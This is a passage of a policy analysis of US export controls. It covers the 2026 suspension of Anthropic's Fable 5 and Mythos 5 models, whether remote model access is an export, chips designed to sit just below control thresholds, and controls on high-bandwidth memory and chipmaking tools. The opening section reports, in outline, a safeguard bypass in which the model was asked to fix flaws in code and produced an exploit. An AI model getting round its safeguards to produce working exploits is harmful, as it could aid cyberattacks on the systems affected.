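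The two sides disagreed about how serious the Amazon finding was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company later reported that all eight other models it tested, including an older and smaller Claude model and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the one exploit.

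Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it is a specific claim that outsiders can check. If it is right, the foreigners who were cut off could get the same capabilities elsewhere, at least for the tasks in the Amazon report. The government may have feared that a small bypass was a sign of worse ones to come. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model that Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and only the safeguards separate the two products. Anthropic said, however, that no tester had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities.

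Negotiations began almost at once, and Lutnick wrote again on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes the terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the annex "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under restriction, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. Mythos 5 probably came back first because it had a short list of known users, whom Commerce could approve by name.

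On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but refused more harmless programming requests. It had also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its strongest models, to notify officials of significant bypasses, and to set aside computing power for government research.

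### Is answering a prompt an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on the military-intelligence rule, section 744.22 of the EAR, and on a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce had never used the second power before, according to an export control expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Both provisions apply only when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers an item, so the central legal question is whether Anthropic did so when a foreigner used Fable 5.

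The model weights are the part of an AI system that fits export law best, since a person who holds them can run the model. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. Anthropic could therefore well have needed a licence for a foreign engineer who worked directly with the weights. Rozenshtein points out that those engineers included some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards.

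Ordinary users type a request and get back an answer, but never receive the weights. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology is "released" when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange such technology or code orally or in writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that a user's exchange with the model does not easily meet this definition, because the user sees neither the weights nor the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of software as outside export controls. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

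The government could reply that distillation changes this. A rival can train another model on a model's answers to enough questions, so access may eventually amount to a transfer of the model's capabilities. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can often reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer executes, but the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of slow reconstruction does not make that a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one. The comparison is legally sound, but it does not cover a user abroad, since sending object code out of the country is an export. The government would still have to argue that sending an answer abroad is like sending the program.

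A better argument for Commerce may be that the answers are technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary for, among other things, the development or use of an item, and working instructions for a controlled hacking tool could fall under that definition. Commerce would then not need to stretch the meaning of "release", because the user plainly receives the answer. But this argument justifies requiring a licence only for such answers. Most people use Fable 5 for other things, and Lutnick restricted the whole model without naming any controlled item that it would help to develop. To defend a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was in dispute.

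Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. They argue that Congress would not need it if Commerce already had the power. But legislators sometimes write bills to settle a doubt, and courts give little weight to a bill that has not become law. The three opinions are stronger evidence, because BIS was interpreting its own rules and companies relied on its interpretation.

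### Can a military-intelligence rule cover every foreigner?

Section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, but Lutnick used it to impose a licence requirement that applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a British government laboratory.

The government gave the risk of diversion as its reason. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes Lutnick as citing an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military intelligence. Diversion can begin in a friendly country, so the rule presumably allows BIS to restrict a sale to Germany if it fears that the buyer will pass the goods to Russia. A Chinese intelligence officer could also open an account under a false name from almost anywhere. Mayer Brown criticises the letter but accepts that the models' reported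 hacking abilities gave this fear a factual basis.

A worldwide ban is harder to reconcile with the wording of the power, which lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports". A requirement covering all exports of a product to all foreigners specifies only the product. If BIS could justify such a requirement by saying that anyone might pass the product on, the list of countries in section 744.22 would limit very little. Mayer Brown calls the scope unprecedented, and the Harvard essay notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

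The Act's emerging-technology provision does not depend on any list of countries, but it sets out an interagency and public-notice process. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, why it believed it could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

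Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the controls had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter. This is a reasonable account of letters under Part 744, but it does not obviously answer the four members, who were asking about a different provision with its own process.

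Anthropic complied and did not go to court over the letter, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It asked the judge to set the directive aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act. That Act exempts export controls from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, so Legion has to show that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution.

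Legion also made an argument based on sanctions law. Congress has barred the President from using that law to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films, and Legion says the model and its answers qualify. This would help if the government defended the letter under the sanctions statute, but Lutnick had cited the export control statute, which has no such exemption.

Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left the judge little to set aside. The judge appears not to have ruled on whether access to a model is an export. The court could still decide that question if it thought Commerce was likely to issue a similar letter. Anthropic's better-known lawsuits instead concern the Pentagon's decision to label the company a "supply chain risk". A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic in that dispute on 25 September 2026 (Wilczynski, Farrell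 and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

### Speed against fair treatment

The argument for letters is strongest where a published rule would give buyers time to react. Nvidia's Chinese customers had no chance to stock up on A100 chips after 26 August 2022, because the restriction applied before they could learn of it. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer's essay, makes a similar case for the Anthropic directive, arguing for stopping the possible export first and settling the technical merits later. The comparison with chips is imperfect, because a chip that has left the country is very hard to get back, whereas a developer can cut off a user of a hosted model at any moment. Delay in restricting a hosted model puts at risk only what users do with it in the meantime, though even a few days might matter if the model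 could write working attacks.

Letters can also be precise. Nvidia's letter named particular chips and destinations, so Nvidia could comply by checking shipping addresses. Anthropic's letter named two models, but it also depended on each user's citizenship, which an internet account does not show. As a result, a restriction meant for foreigners also disabled the models for Americans. Commerce could have learned of this problem by asking Anthropic beforehand. It would have asked in a public rulemaking, where firms usually explain such difficulties in their comments.

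Because a letter binds only the company that receives it, competitors can end up under different rules. For six days in May 2025, Cadence needed a licence for sales to China, but Synopsys had not yet been told that it would need one too. In 2026 Commerce restricted Anthropic's models under threat of criminal penalties. Rozenshtein noted that the department reportedly planned nothing similar for other models with comparable hacking abilities. On the day of the second Lutnick letter, another developer released new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

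Such differences also make it hard to tell a security decision from a grudge. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export restrictions. This does not prove that Lutnick acted from hostility, and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an official who blamed Anthropic's response to the vulnerabilities. But because Commerce published neither its evidence nor a standard, outsiders cannot check whether another company would have received the same letter.

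Lack of notice may also weaken cooperation. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary system in which developers would show their models to the government before release. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch and, a person close to the company told Reuters, had received approval, but it still got the letter. Kessler told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers stay outside the voluntary system, and that the companies are now aware of this. The threat may well persuade some developers to take part, but others could conclude from Anthropic's experience that taking part offers little protection.

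The objections would matter less if letters were rare and public rules soon replaced them, as in 2022. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, by July 2026 BIS had added no names to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, warned in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". When a Republican asked about public rules, Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

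Commerce had a public alternative that was quicker than an ordinary list entry. Mayer Brown suggests ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that BIS wants to control before it has settled on a permanent entry. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. The rule took effect immediately, every exporter could read it, and the departments of Defense and State had to agree to it. For AI models, BIS would have had to define the dangerous capability in terms that any developer could test. The tests of the Amazon technique suggest this would have been difficult, since several models already on sale could do the same thing.

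## What happens to chips just below the thresholds?

Chip designers can plan around a published threshold but not a private letter. Since October 2022 Nvidia has repeatedly designed data-centre chips for China that stay just under the US limits. US officials have responded by changing the limits or restricting the new chips.

### From the A800 to the H20

The first version of entry 3A090 covered only chips that reached both a processing performance of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips. Exporters calculated processing performance in much the same way as today's TPP. Link speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which constantly share their results. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s.

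Nvidia cut the A100's link speed to 400 GB/s, kept its computing speed, and announced the result as the A800 in November 2022. In March 2023 it did the same to the H100, whose links normally run at 900 GB/s in large servers. The resulting H800 had 400 GB/s links but a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Neither chip needed a licence for China, because each was below one of the two limits. Biren, a Shanghai company which used TSMC to manufacture its chips, similarly lowered the published link speed of its BR100 from 640 to 576 GB/s.

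BIS (2025) later explained that it had learned of unlisted chips that were nearly as good as the listed ones for training AI models. In October 2023 it dropped link speed from the entry and introduced the current tests for TPP and performance density, which put both the A800 and the H800 in 3A090.a. The new limits were due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that they already applied to its data-centre chips. By August 2023, Chinese technology companies had reportedly ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery in 2024.

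Nvidia then designed the H20 for the new tests. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 814 mm² of silicon.

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's TPP is 32 (1.3%) below the 2,400 limit in 3A090.b. Its density also has to stay under 3.2, because the entry covers chips at or above that density if their TPP is at least 1,600. A chip with a TPP of almost 2,400 therefore needs about 750 mm² of silicon (2,400 ÷ 3.2). The H20's die is as big as the H100's but has 15% of its TPP. The density test made Nvidia use as much advanced silicon for each H20 as for an H100, though it did not prevent the redesign.

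Nvidia prepared two smaller cards for China at the same time. The L20 had a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.1. The L2 was much denser, at about 5.2, but its TPP was 1,544, and density doesn't count below 1,600.

The thresholds in entry 3A090 do not depend on how fast a processor reads its memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, at about 4,000 GB/s against 3,350. Memory speed matters most when a finished model answers a user, because an ordinary model has to read all its weights to produce each word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion weights, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 70 GB. An H20 can read it at most 57 times a second and an H100 at most 48, so for a single user the unlisted H20 can generate text faster than the listed H100. The H100 is still much faster for training, where arithmetic usually limits speed.

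In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold in a way that enabled AI, she would control it the next day. The letter that stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China came 16 months later, under another administration. It also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing another card for China with a memory speed of 1,398 GB/s, just below the government's new limit of 1,400 GB/s.

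| Chip | Launch | Limit it stayed under | Its value | What stopped it | Time on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | Links of 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | October 2023 rule | 11 months |
| H800 | March 2023 | Links of 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | October 2023 rule | 7 months |
| H20 | February 2024 (early orders) | TPP of 2,400 | 2,368 | April 2025 letter | 14 months |

BIS has not moved the list threshold to cover the H20. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule did not change the technical parameters. Another company could therefore design a chip with the H20's specifications and it would still fall under no paragraph of 3A090, although BIS could send that company a letter too.

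Designing a chip to fall just below a threshold is lawful, and if BIS has set the threshold correctly, it should be content to see that chip sold. The list failed with the H800, because it let buyers get the H100's full computing power with slower links between chips. The H20 is a harder case because it was much worse than the H100 for training, as the 2023 rule intended, but officials objected to it partly for a property the rule did not cover.

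### Advance notice of shipments

BIS collects some information about chips near the limits. In October 2022 it added a paragraph for less powerful chips to 3A991, a lightly controlled entry. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the paragraph's lower limit as 8 trillion operations a second, which some phone processors exceed. Exporters put the entry's code on the customs declaration, so the government can see what leaves the United States. But a chip made in Taiwan can go straight to China without an American declaration.

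The October 2023 rule added a notification system, License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). A licence exception lets a seller ship a listed item without a licence if the sale meets certain conditions. Under NAC, the seller notifies BIS 25 days before shipping to Macau, a D:5 country or a company from a restricted country, and BIS either lets the sale go ahead or requires a licence application. According to BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, the exception covers everything in 3A090 except data-centre chips that meet the limits of 3A090.a. It therefore mainly applies to the middle band in 3A090.b and to very fast consumer products such as gaming cards.

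The NAC exception appears to still be in force. BIS split it in April 2024 so that sales to less sensitive destinations could go ahead without notice under a companion exception (Federal Register, 2024). Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740*, a copy of the regulations from August 2026, still lists both. The November 2026 rule removed several licence exceptions, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) does not list NAC among them.

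NAC applies only to chips that are already on the list, so Nvidia did not have to notify BIS before it shipped an H20. Sellers can also design chips to fall below the notification threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300, needed a notice or a licence before it could be shipped to China. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090 D, which needs neither because its TPP of about 4,700 is below the 4,800 limit for consumer chips.

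### Presuming that a chip is on the list

Thresholds also give dishonest customers a reason to understate what a chip can do. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, depends largely on what its customer tells it. In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits in 3A090. A customer could also order chips with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company combine several of them in one package. BIS acknowledged that foundries could not always check a customer's claims, because contracts may forbid them to analyse the design file and the chip's performance is hard to work out from the file.

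BIS therefore chose properties that are easier to verify. Since January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced-node logic chip (16/14 nanometres or finer, or with non-planar transistors) belongs in 3A090.a. The presumption does not apply if BIS has approved the designer or if the designer is "authorised". An authorised designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of certain, mostly allied, countries, have no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and give the foundry information about its products. The foundry reports this information to BIS, every quarter according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

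For other designers, the foundry or an approved packaging company could attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion and a high-end phone processor about 20 billion, so most ordinary chips could be cleared this way without trusting the designer.

In November 2026 BIS closed the attestation route for designers that are in, or have an ultimate parent in, a country where the strongest chips need a licence. These countries include China and now also the five, such as Malaysia, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Suppose a Malaysian start-up designs a car processor with 8 billion transistors for a 12-nanometre process. Before the change, the start-up could get its chips if an approved packager counted the transistors. Now it needs BIS approval, since Malaysia is not one of the countries whose designers can be authorised. Without that approval,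 the foundry needs a licence wherever the chips are going, even though a car processor's TPP is far below 4,800. Holland & Knight point out that designers in Israel cannot qualify as authorised either.

The change affected ordinary chips within days. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that TSMC had held back some shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked their status, and that phone and car chips were among the products at risk. The article presents the 16/14-nanometre presumption as new, but the presumption dates from January 2025. The change took away the easiest way for some designers to avoid it. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, semiconductor companies had used the packagers' attestations to process orders from designers in third countries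 quickly, and the change could hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms.

BIS made the change because Chinese companies can order chips through firms they set up elsewhere. A false statement about performance is less useful to such a firm if BIS examines the firm itself. However, BIS must also process applications from every honest designer in these countries. Even authorised designers in Taiwan and Europe must eventually apply. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved their deadline from 13 April to 31 December 2026, partly to give officials more time for the applications. After that date, a designer counts as authorised for only 180 days from the day it applies, so a slow decision could stop a lawful product.

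A packager's attestation also seems a fairly good safeguard for a chip with 8 billion transistors, if the packager is honest and knows what goes into the final package. BIS had approved those packagers itself. The case for closing this route is stronger for chips near 30 billion transistors, because a customer might still combine several after they leave the packager. A lower transistor limit for the affected countries would have dealt with that risk while still allowing the start-up's car processor.

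### A higher line for sales to China

While BIS was tightening the rules for foundries, it relaxed them for some of the chips that 3A090 was written to stop. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government receiving 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some listed chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s.

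Chips just below the thresholds remain on the list and still need a licence. BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X comes close to both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing products. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above the limits. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, whose export the government had stopped nine months earlier.

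The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) mostly protect American buyers. The chip must already be on sale in the United States. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers, so a company that has sold 400,000 units at home can send at most 200,000. An independent American laboratory must also confirm the chip's specifications by testing, in the United States, a sample from every shipment. The applicant must list remote users whose headquarters or parent companies are in China, Russia or several other countries.

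The new policy has some odd results. A shipment straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, because the policy covers only exports from the United States. A Chinese company that wants H200s gets case-by-case review if its data centre is in Shanghai, but faces a presumption of denial if it is in Germany. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

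The policy gives up much of what the 2023 thresholds were for. BIS had restricted the H800 because it was almost as good as the H100 for training, and the H200 has the same TPP as the H100 with faster memory. The policy can still be defended as a way to earn revenue and keep Chinese developers dependent on American products while the United States uses better ones. The new limits control how far the chips China buys lag behind the newest American ones, and the half-of-US-sales condition controls how many it can buy. Whether these controls are enough depends on how BIS decides individual cases.

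### Can weaker chips train strong models?

In November 2024 Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, published *Whack-a-Chip*, which argued that export controls centred on hardware were futile. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that has 389 billion weights and uses 52 billion at a time. They argued that Tencent could power it with H20s, which were still on open sale in China. *Whack-a-Chip* also argued that better software and model designs had let Chinese companies get more out of weaker hardware, eroding the advantage that the controls were meant to give the United States, and that Chinese laboratories were using restricted chips.

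How much this proves depends on what the chips are used for. Running a finished model, or fine-tuning it (adjusting it with further training), takes far less computing than the original training. The H20's fast memory makes it especially suited to running models. A company that can fine-tune and run a model on H20s may still need stronger chips to train the next one from scratch.

A month later DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported a more striking example. It had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's engineers reorganised the computation to compensate for the H800's slow links and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication. This supports the Berkeley authors' point that clever engineering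 helps, but the H800's TPP of about 15,800 is well above the 2023 threshold. The result is therefore better evidence that the 2022 threshold was badly drawn than that a developer can do the same on chips below the 2023 one.

Chinese developers have described the controls as a constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge, compared with leading closed models, to the smaller amount of computation used in training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Developers who are behind have a motive to blame their equipment. But the V3.2 report also said that DeepSeek planned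 to close the gap by using more computation, an expensive step that suggests the company believes its own explanation.

The evidence on Chinese-made chips is mixed too. Huawei reported in May 2025 that it had trained a model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 of its own Ascend processors. In August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

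### Slowing without stopping

*Whack-a-Chip* judged the controls by whether Chinese companies could still produce strong models. A defender of the controls can answer that a threshold may also work by making each model slower or more expensive to train, and the reported training run for V3 can be used to estimate by how much. If speed depended only on TPP, an H20 would need about 6.7 hours to do what an H800 does in one hour (15,800 ÷ 2,368). DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have taken roughly 57 days. The same number of H20s would take a little over a year, and finishing in 57 days would require about 13,700 of them. At half the H800's rental price, the H20s would still cost more than three times as much. They would also use nearly four times the electricity, even though an H20 draws up to 400 watts and an H800 up to 700.

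This calculation is rough, since the H20's faster memory and links would help it, while dividing the work among more chips usually wastes some of their time. A company as rich as Tencent can afford to pay three times $5.6 million for one training run. The multiplier matters more for the largest models and the many experiments behind each one, where a company may be unable to get enough chips or electricity at any price. This fits the Chinese developers' accounts that they can build good models but have less computing power left for research.

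A rule also has to come early enough to be useful. Chinese companies kept the A800s and H800s they had bought before October 2023, and DeepSeek was still training on H800s more than a year later. Each month between a chip's launch and the rule covering it therefore adds to a stock of hardware that stays in use for years. The H20 was on sale for longer than either of its predecessors, but each H20 added much less training capacity.

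In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made a different objection. He called the controls a failure because they had pushed Chinese customers towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers, whose sales then paid for better chips. If that is right, a threshold could raise costs for a few years but leave China less dependent on American technology afterwards. The argument is weaker if Huawei cannot make enough advanced chips to replace Nvidia's, however much customers are willing to pay. That depends on whether Chinese plants can obtain the necessary machines and parts.

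## How are specialised parts and chipmaking tools covered?

An advanced chip plant needs more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, and five companies supply most of them: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research from the US, ASML from the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron from Japan. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates their combined share of the world market at 80–85%. Their most capable machines are on the US control list, but many of the parts inside those machines are not.

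### Why a machine can be on the list without its parts

A list entry describes what a machine can do, such as firing ions at 20 keV. A vacuum pump is harder to define this way because the same model may be used in an ion machine and in a drug factory's freeze-dryer. To list the pump, BIS would need a measurement that separates pumps for chip plants from all the others, and often no such measurement exists.

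Some tool entries also cover parts, because they extend to "specially designed" components and accessories. Roughly, a component meets that test if it is for use in or with a listed machine. The EAR then exclude screws, washers and springs, along with any part equivalent to one already in production for an unlisted machine. For example, a lens made for one listed lithography machine (which uses light to print circuit patterns onto wafers) stays controlled, but a power supply that also fits older, unlisted machines probably does not. A supplier can influence whether a pump is controlled by designing it for both listed and unlisted machines from the start.

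A part exported inside a machine generally shares the machine's classification, but the exporter has to classify the same part separately when it ships alone as a spare.

Photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats a wafer before printing, has its own entry (3C002). One paragraph of that entry covers resists tuned for wavelengths below 193 nanometres. The deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that print China's most advanced chips work at exactly 193 nanometres, so that paragraph does not cover the resist they use.

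Export control lists cannot include servicing because it is an activity. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead requires Americans to get a licence before they support plants that make advanced chips, including by repairing machines already installed there. A Dutch engineer working for ASML usually needs no US licence for the same repair. In December 2024 BIS also added red flags for service requests, which require a supplier to make inquiries if someone has altered a machine for more advanced work since its export, or if the machine may have arrived without the licence it needed.

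### Chinese toolmakers and a fourth valve buyer

Controls on finished chipmaking machines work best against a country that has to import them. A country that builds its own still needs parts, and toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other firms. ASML depends on Germany's Zeiss for all its critical optics, and warned in its 2024 annual report that without Zeiss it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Chinese toolmakers have no domestic supplier of that quality, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, and have been looking for less efficient substitutes.

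Chinese companies are nevertheless gaining ground in other kinds of equipment. The committee cites estimates that their share of the home market for tools rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (December 2026) cites the broker Bernstein's estimate that the share is over a quarter this year.

Under an end-use control from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a seller needs a licence if it knows that a restricted-country company will use an item to develop or produce certain kinds of chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 BIS added more kinds of equipment and clarified that the rule still applies when somebody abroad first builds the item into another component. But the rule covers only items "specified on the CCL", the Commerce Control List, so it excludes EAR99 goods.

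Suppose a fourth customer, a Chinese company that builds etching machines, orders the same valve as the university, the listed company and the chip plant. The valve is EAR99, so the toolmaker rule does not apply, even if the seller knows which machine the valve will go into. The seller would need a licence to send the valve directly to an advanced chip plant. It might also need one if it knew that the finished etching machine was going to such a plant, but a valve maker will seldom know that. Some corrosion-resistant valves are on the control list because they can be used to make chemical weapons, and the toolmaker rule does require a licence for those.

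BIS can close this gap for a particular buyer by adding it to the Entity List. In December 2024, BIS added Chinese companies to make it harder for them to build tools. But their legally distinct subsidiaries can still order valves while the Affiliates Rule is suspended.

### How BIS came to list high-bandwidth memory

BIS has listed one important component of AI chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor, with thousands of connections between the two. Ordinary memory supplies data too slowly for a modern AI chip, so the processor would sit idle much of the time.

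Until December 2024, entry 3A090 did not cover HBM sold on its own. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still buy the same kind of memory from Samsung and put it next to its own processor. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and some Chinese start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected restrictions, and that China had accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, later estimated Huawei's stock at about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of its best AI processors.

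The Bureau of Industry and Security added HBM to the list as 3A090.c on 2 December 2024, but sellers did not have to comply until 31 December. The threshold is a density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack or package (mm²)

The entry covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per mm². An HBM2E stack, for example, moves about 460 GB/s and occupies about 110 mm², a density of 4.2. A typical graphics memory chip moves 64 GB/s and occupies 168 mm², a density of 0.4. All the HBM then in production was above the limit. BIS chose density because designers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks.

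Most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, so controlling only American exports would have achieved little. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls Korean HBM through its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. BIS presumes denial for most sales to China and approval for sales to plants there owned by companies from elsewhere. A licence exception also lets American and allied companies send HBM with a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre to packaging plants that such companies own in China, provided they track what comes back.

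The entry covers only HBM that ships separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged HBM with a processor, only the processor's classification counts. Nvidia's H20 stayed off the list even though it carried 96 GB of HBM. SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that one supply chain was exploiting this by attaching HBM to a cheap logic chip with weak solder, so that the buyer could remove the memory. BIS presumably left out packaged memory because it would otherwise have had to control many ordinary products because of one component.

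There is some evidence that the listing has restricted China's supply of HBM. The US government estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI processors in 2025. Another analysis, cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP, put that year's output of Huawei's most powerful processor at 800,000 because of stockpiles, but expected it to fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if Chinese HBM production remained a bottleneck. Both estimates are uncertain, and they differ mostly over how much Huawei had stockpiled. According to the Financial Times, Chinese officials asked for looser HBM controls during the 2025 trade talks, which also suggests a shortage.

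HBM remains on the list in December 2026. CXMT, a memory maker that plans to mass-produce HBM, is the main Chinese company trying to replace the imports. BIS prepared for this by changing its definition of advanced-node memory. The definition used to depend on the spacing of features on a chip, which manufacturers could leave unchanged while stacking more layers. It now depends on the amount of memory per square millimetre, so a plant that makes HBM falls under the advanced-node end-use rule.

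### Machines that contain one American chip

Under the two foreign direct product rules of December 2024, a single chip can bring a foreign chipmaking machine under the EAR. BIS also removed the minimum-content exemption for these machines. Suppose a factory in Malaysia builds a $5 million etching machine whose only American part is a $5 controller chip. American content is 0.0001% of the price, far below the usual 25% threshold. Without the exemption, the machine is still covered if the chip matches an entry in the electronics, computer or telecommunications categories. If the chip came from Taiwan instead, a foreign direct product rule would have the same effect.

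The destination-based rule covers the most sensitive machines going to anybody in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule for buyers with a Footnote 5 marker on the Entity List covers a longer list of equipment, including many "specially designed" parts. It also applies when the seller knows such a part will go into equipment a marked company has ordered, even if the part is going to somebody else.

Valves, lenses and photoresist contain no chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still claim jurisdiction over them by showing that essential equipment in the factory that made them came from American technology, but a seller cannot presume this as easily as with a chip. BIS states that the Footnote 5 rule covers only goods that match certain list entries. A Japanese valve with no list entry can therefore go to a Chinese toolmaker marked with Footnote 5 without an American licence.

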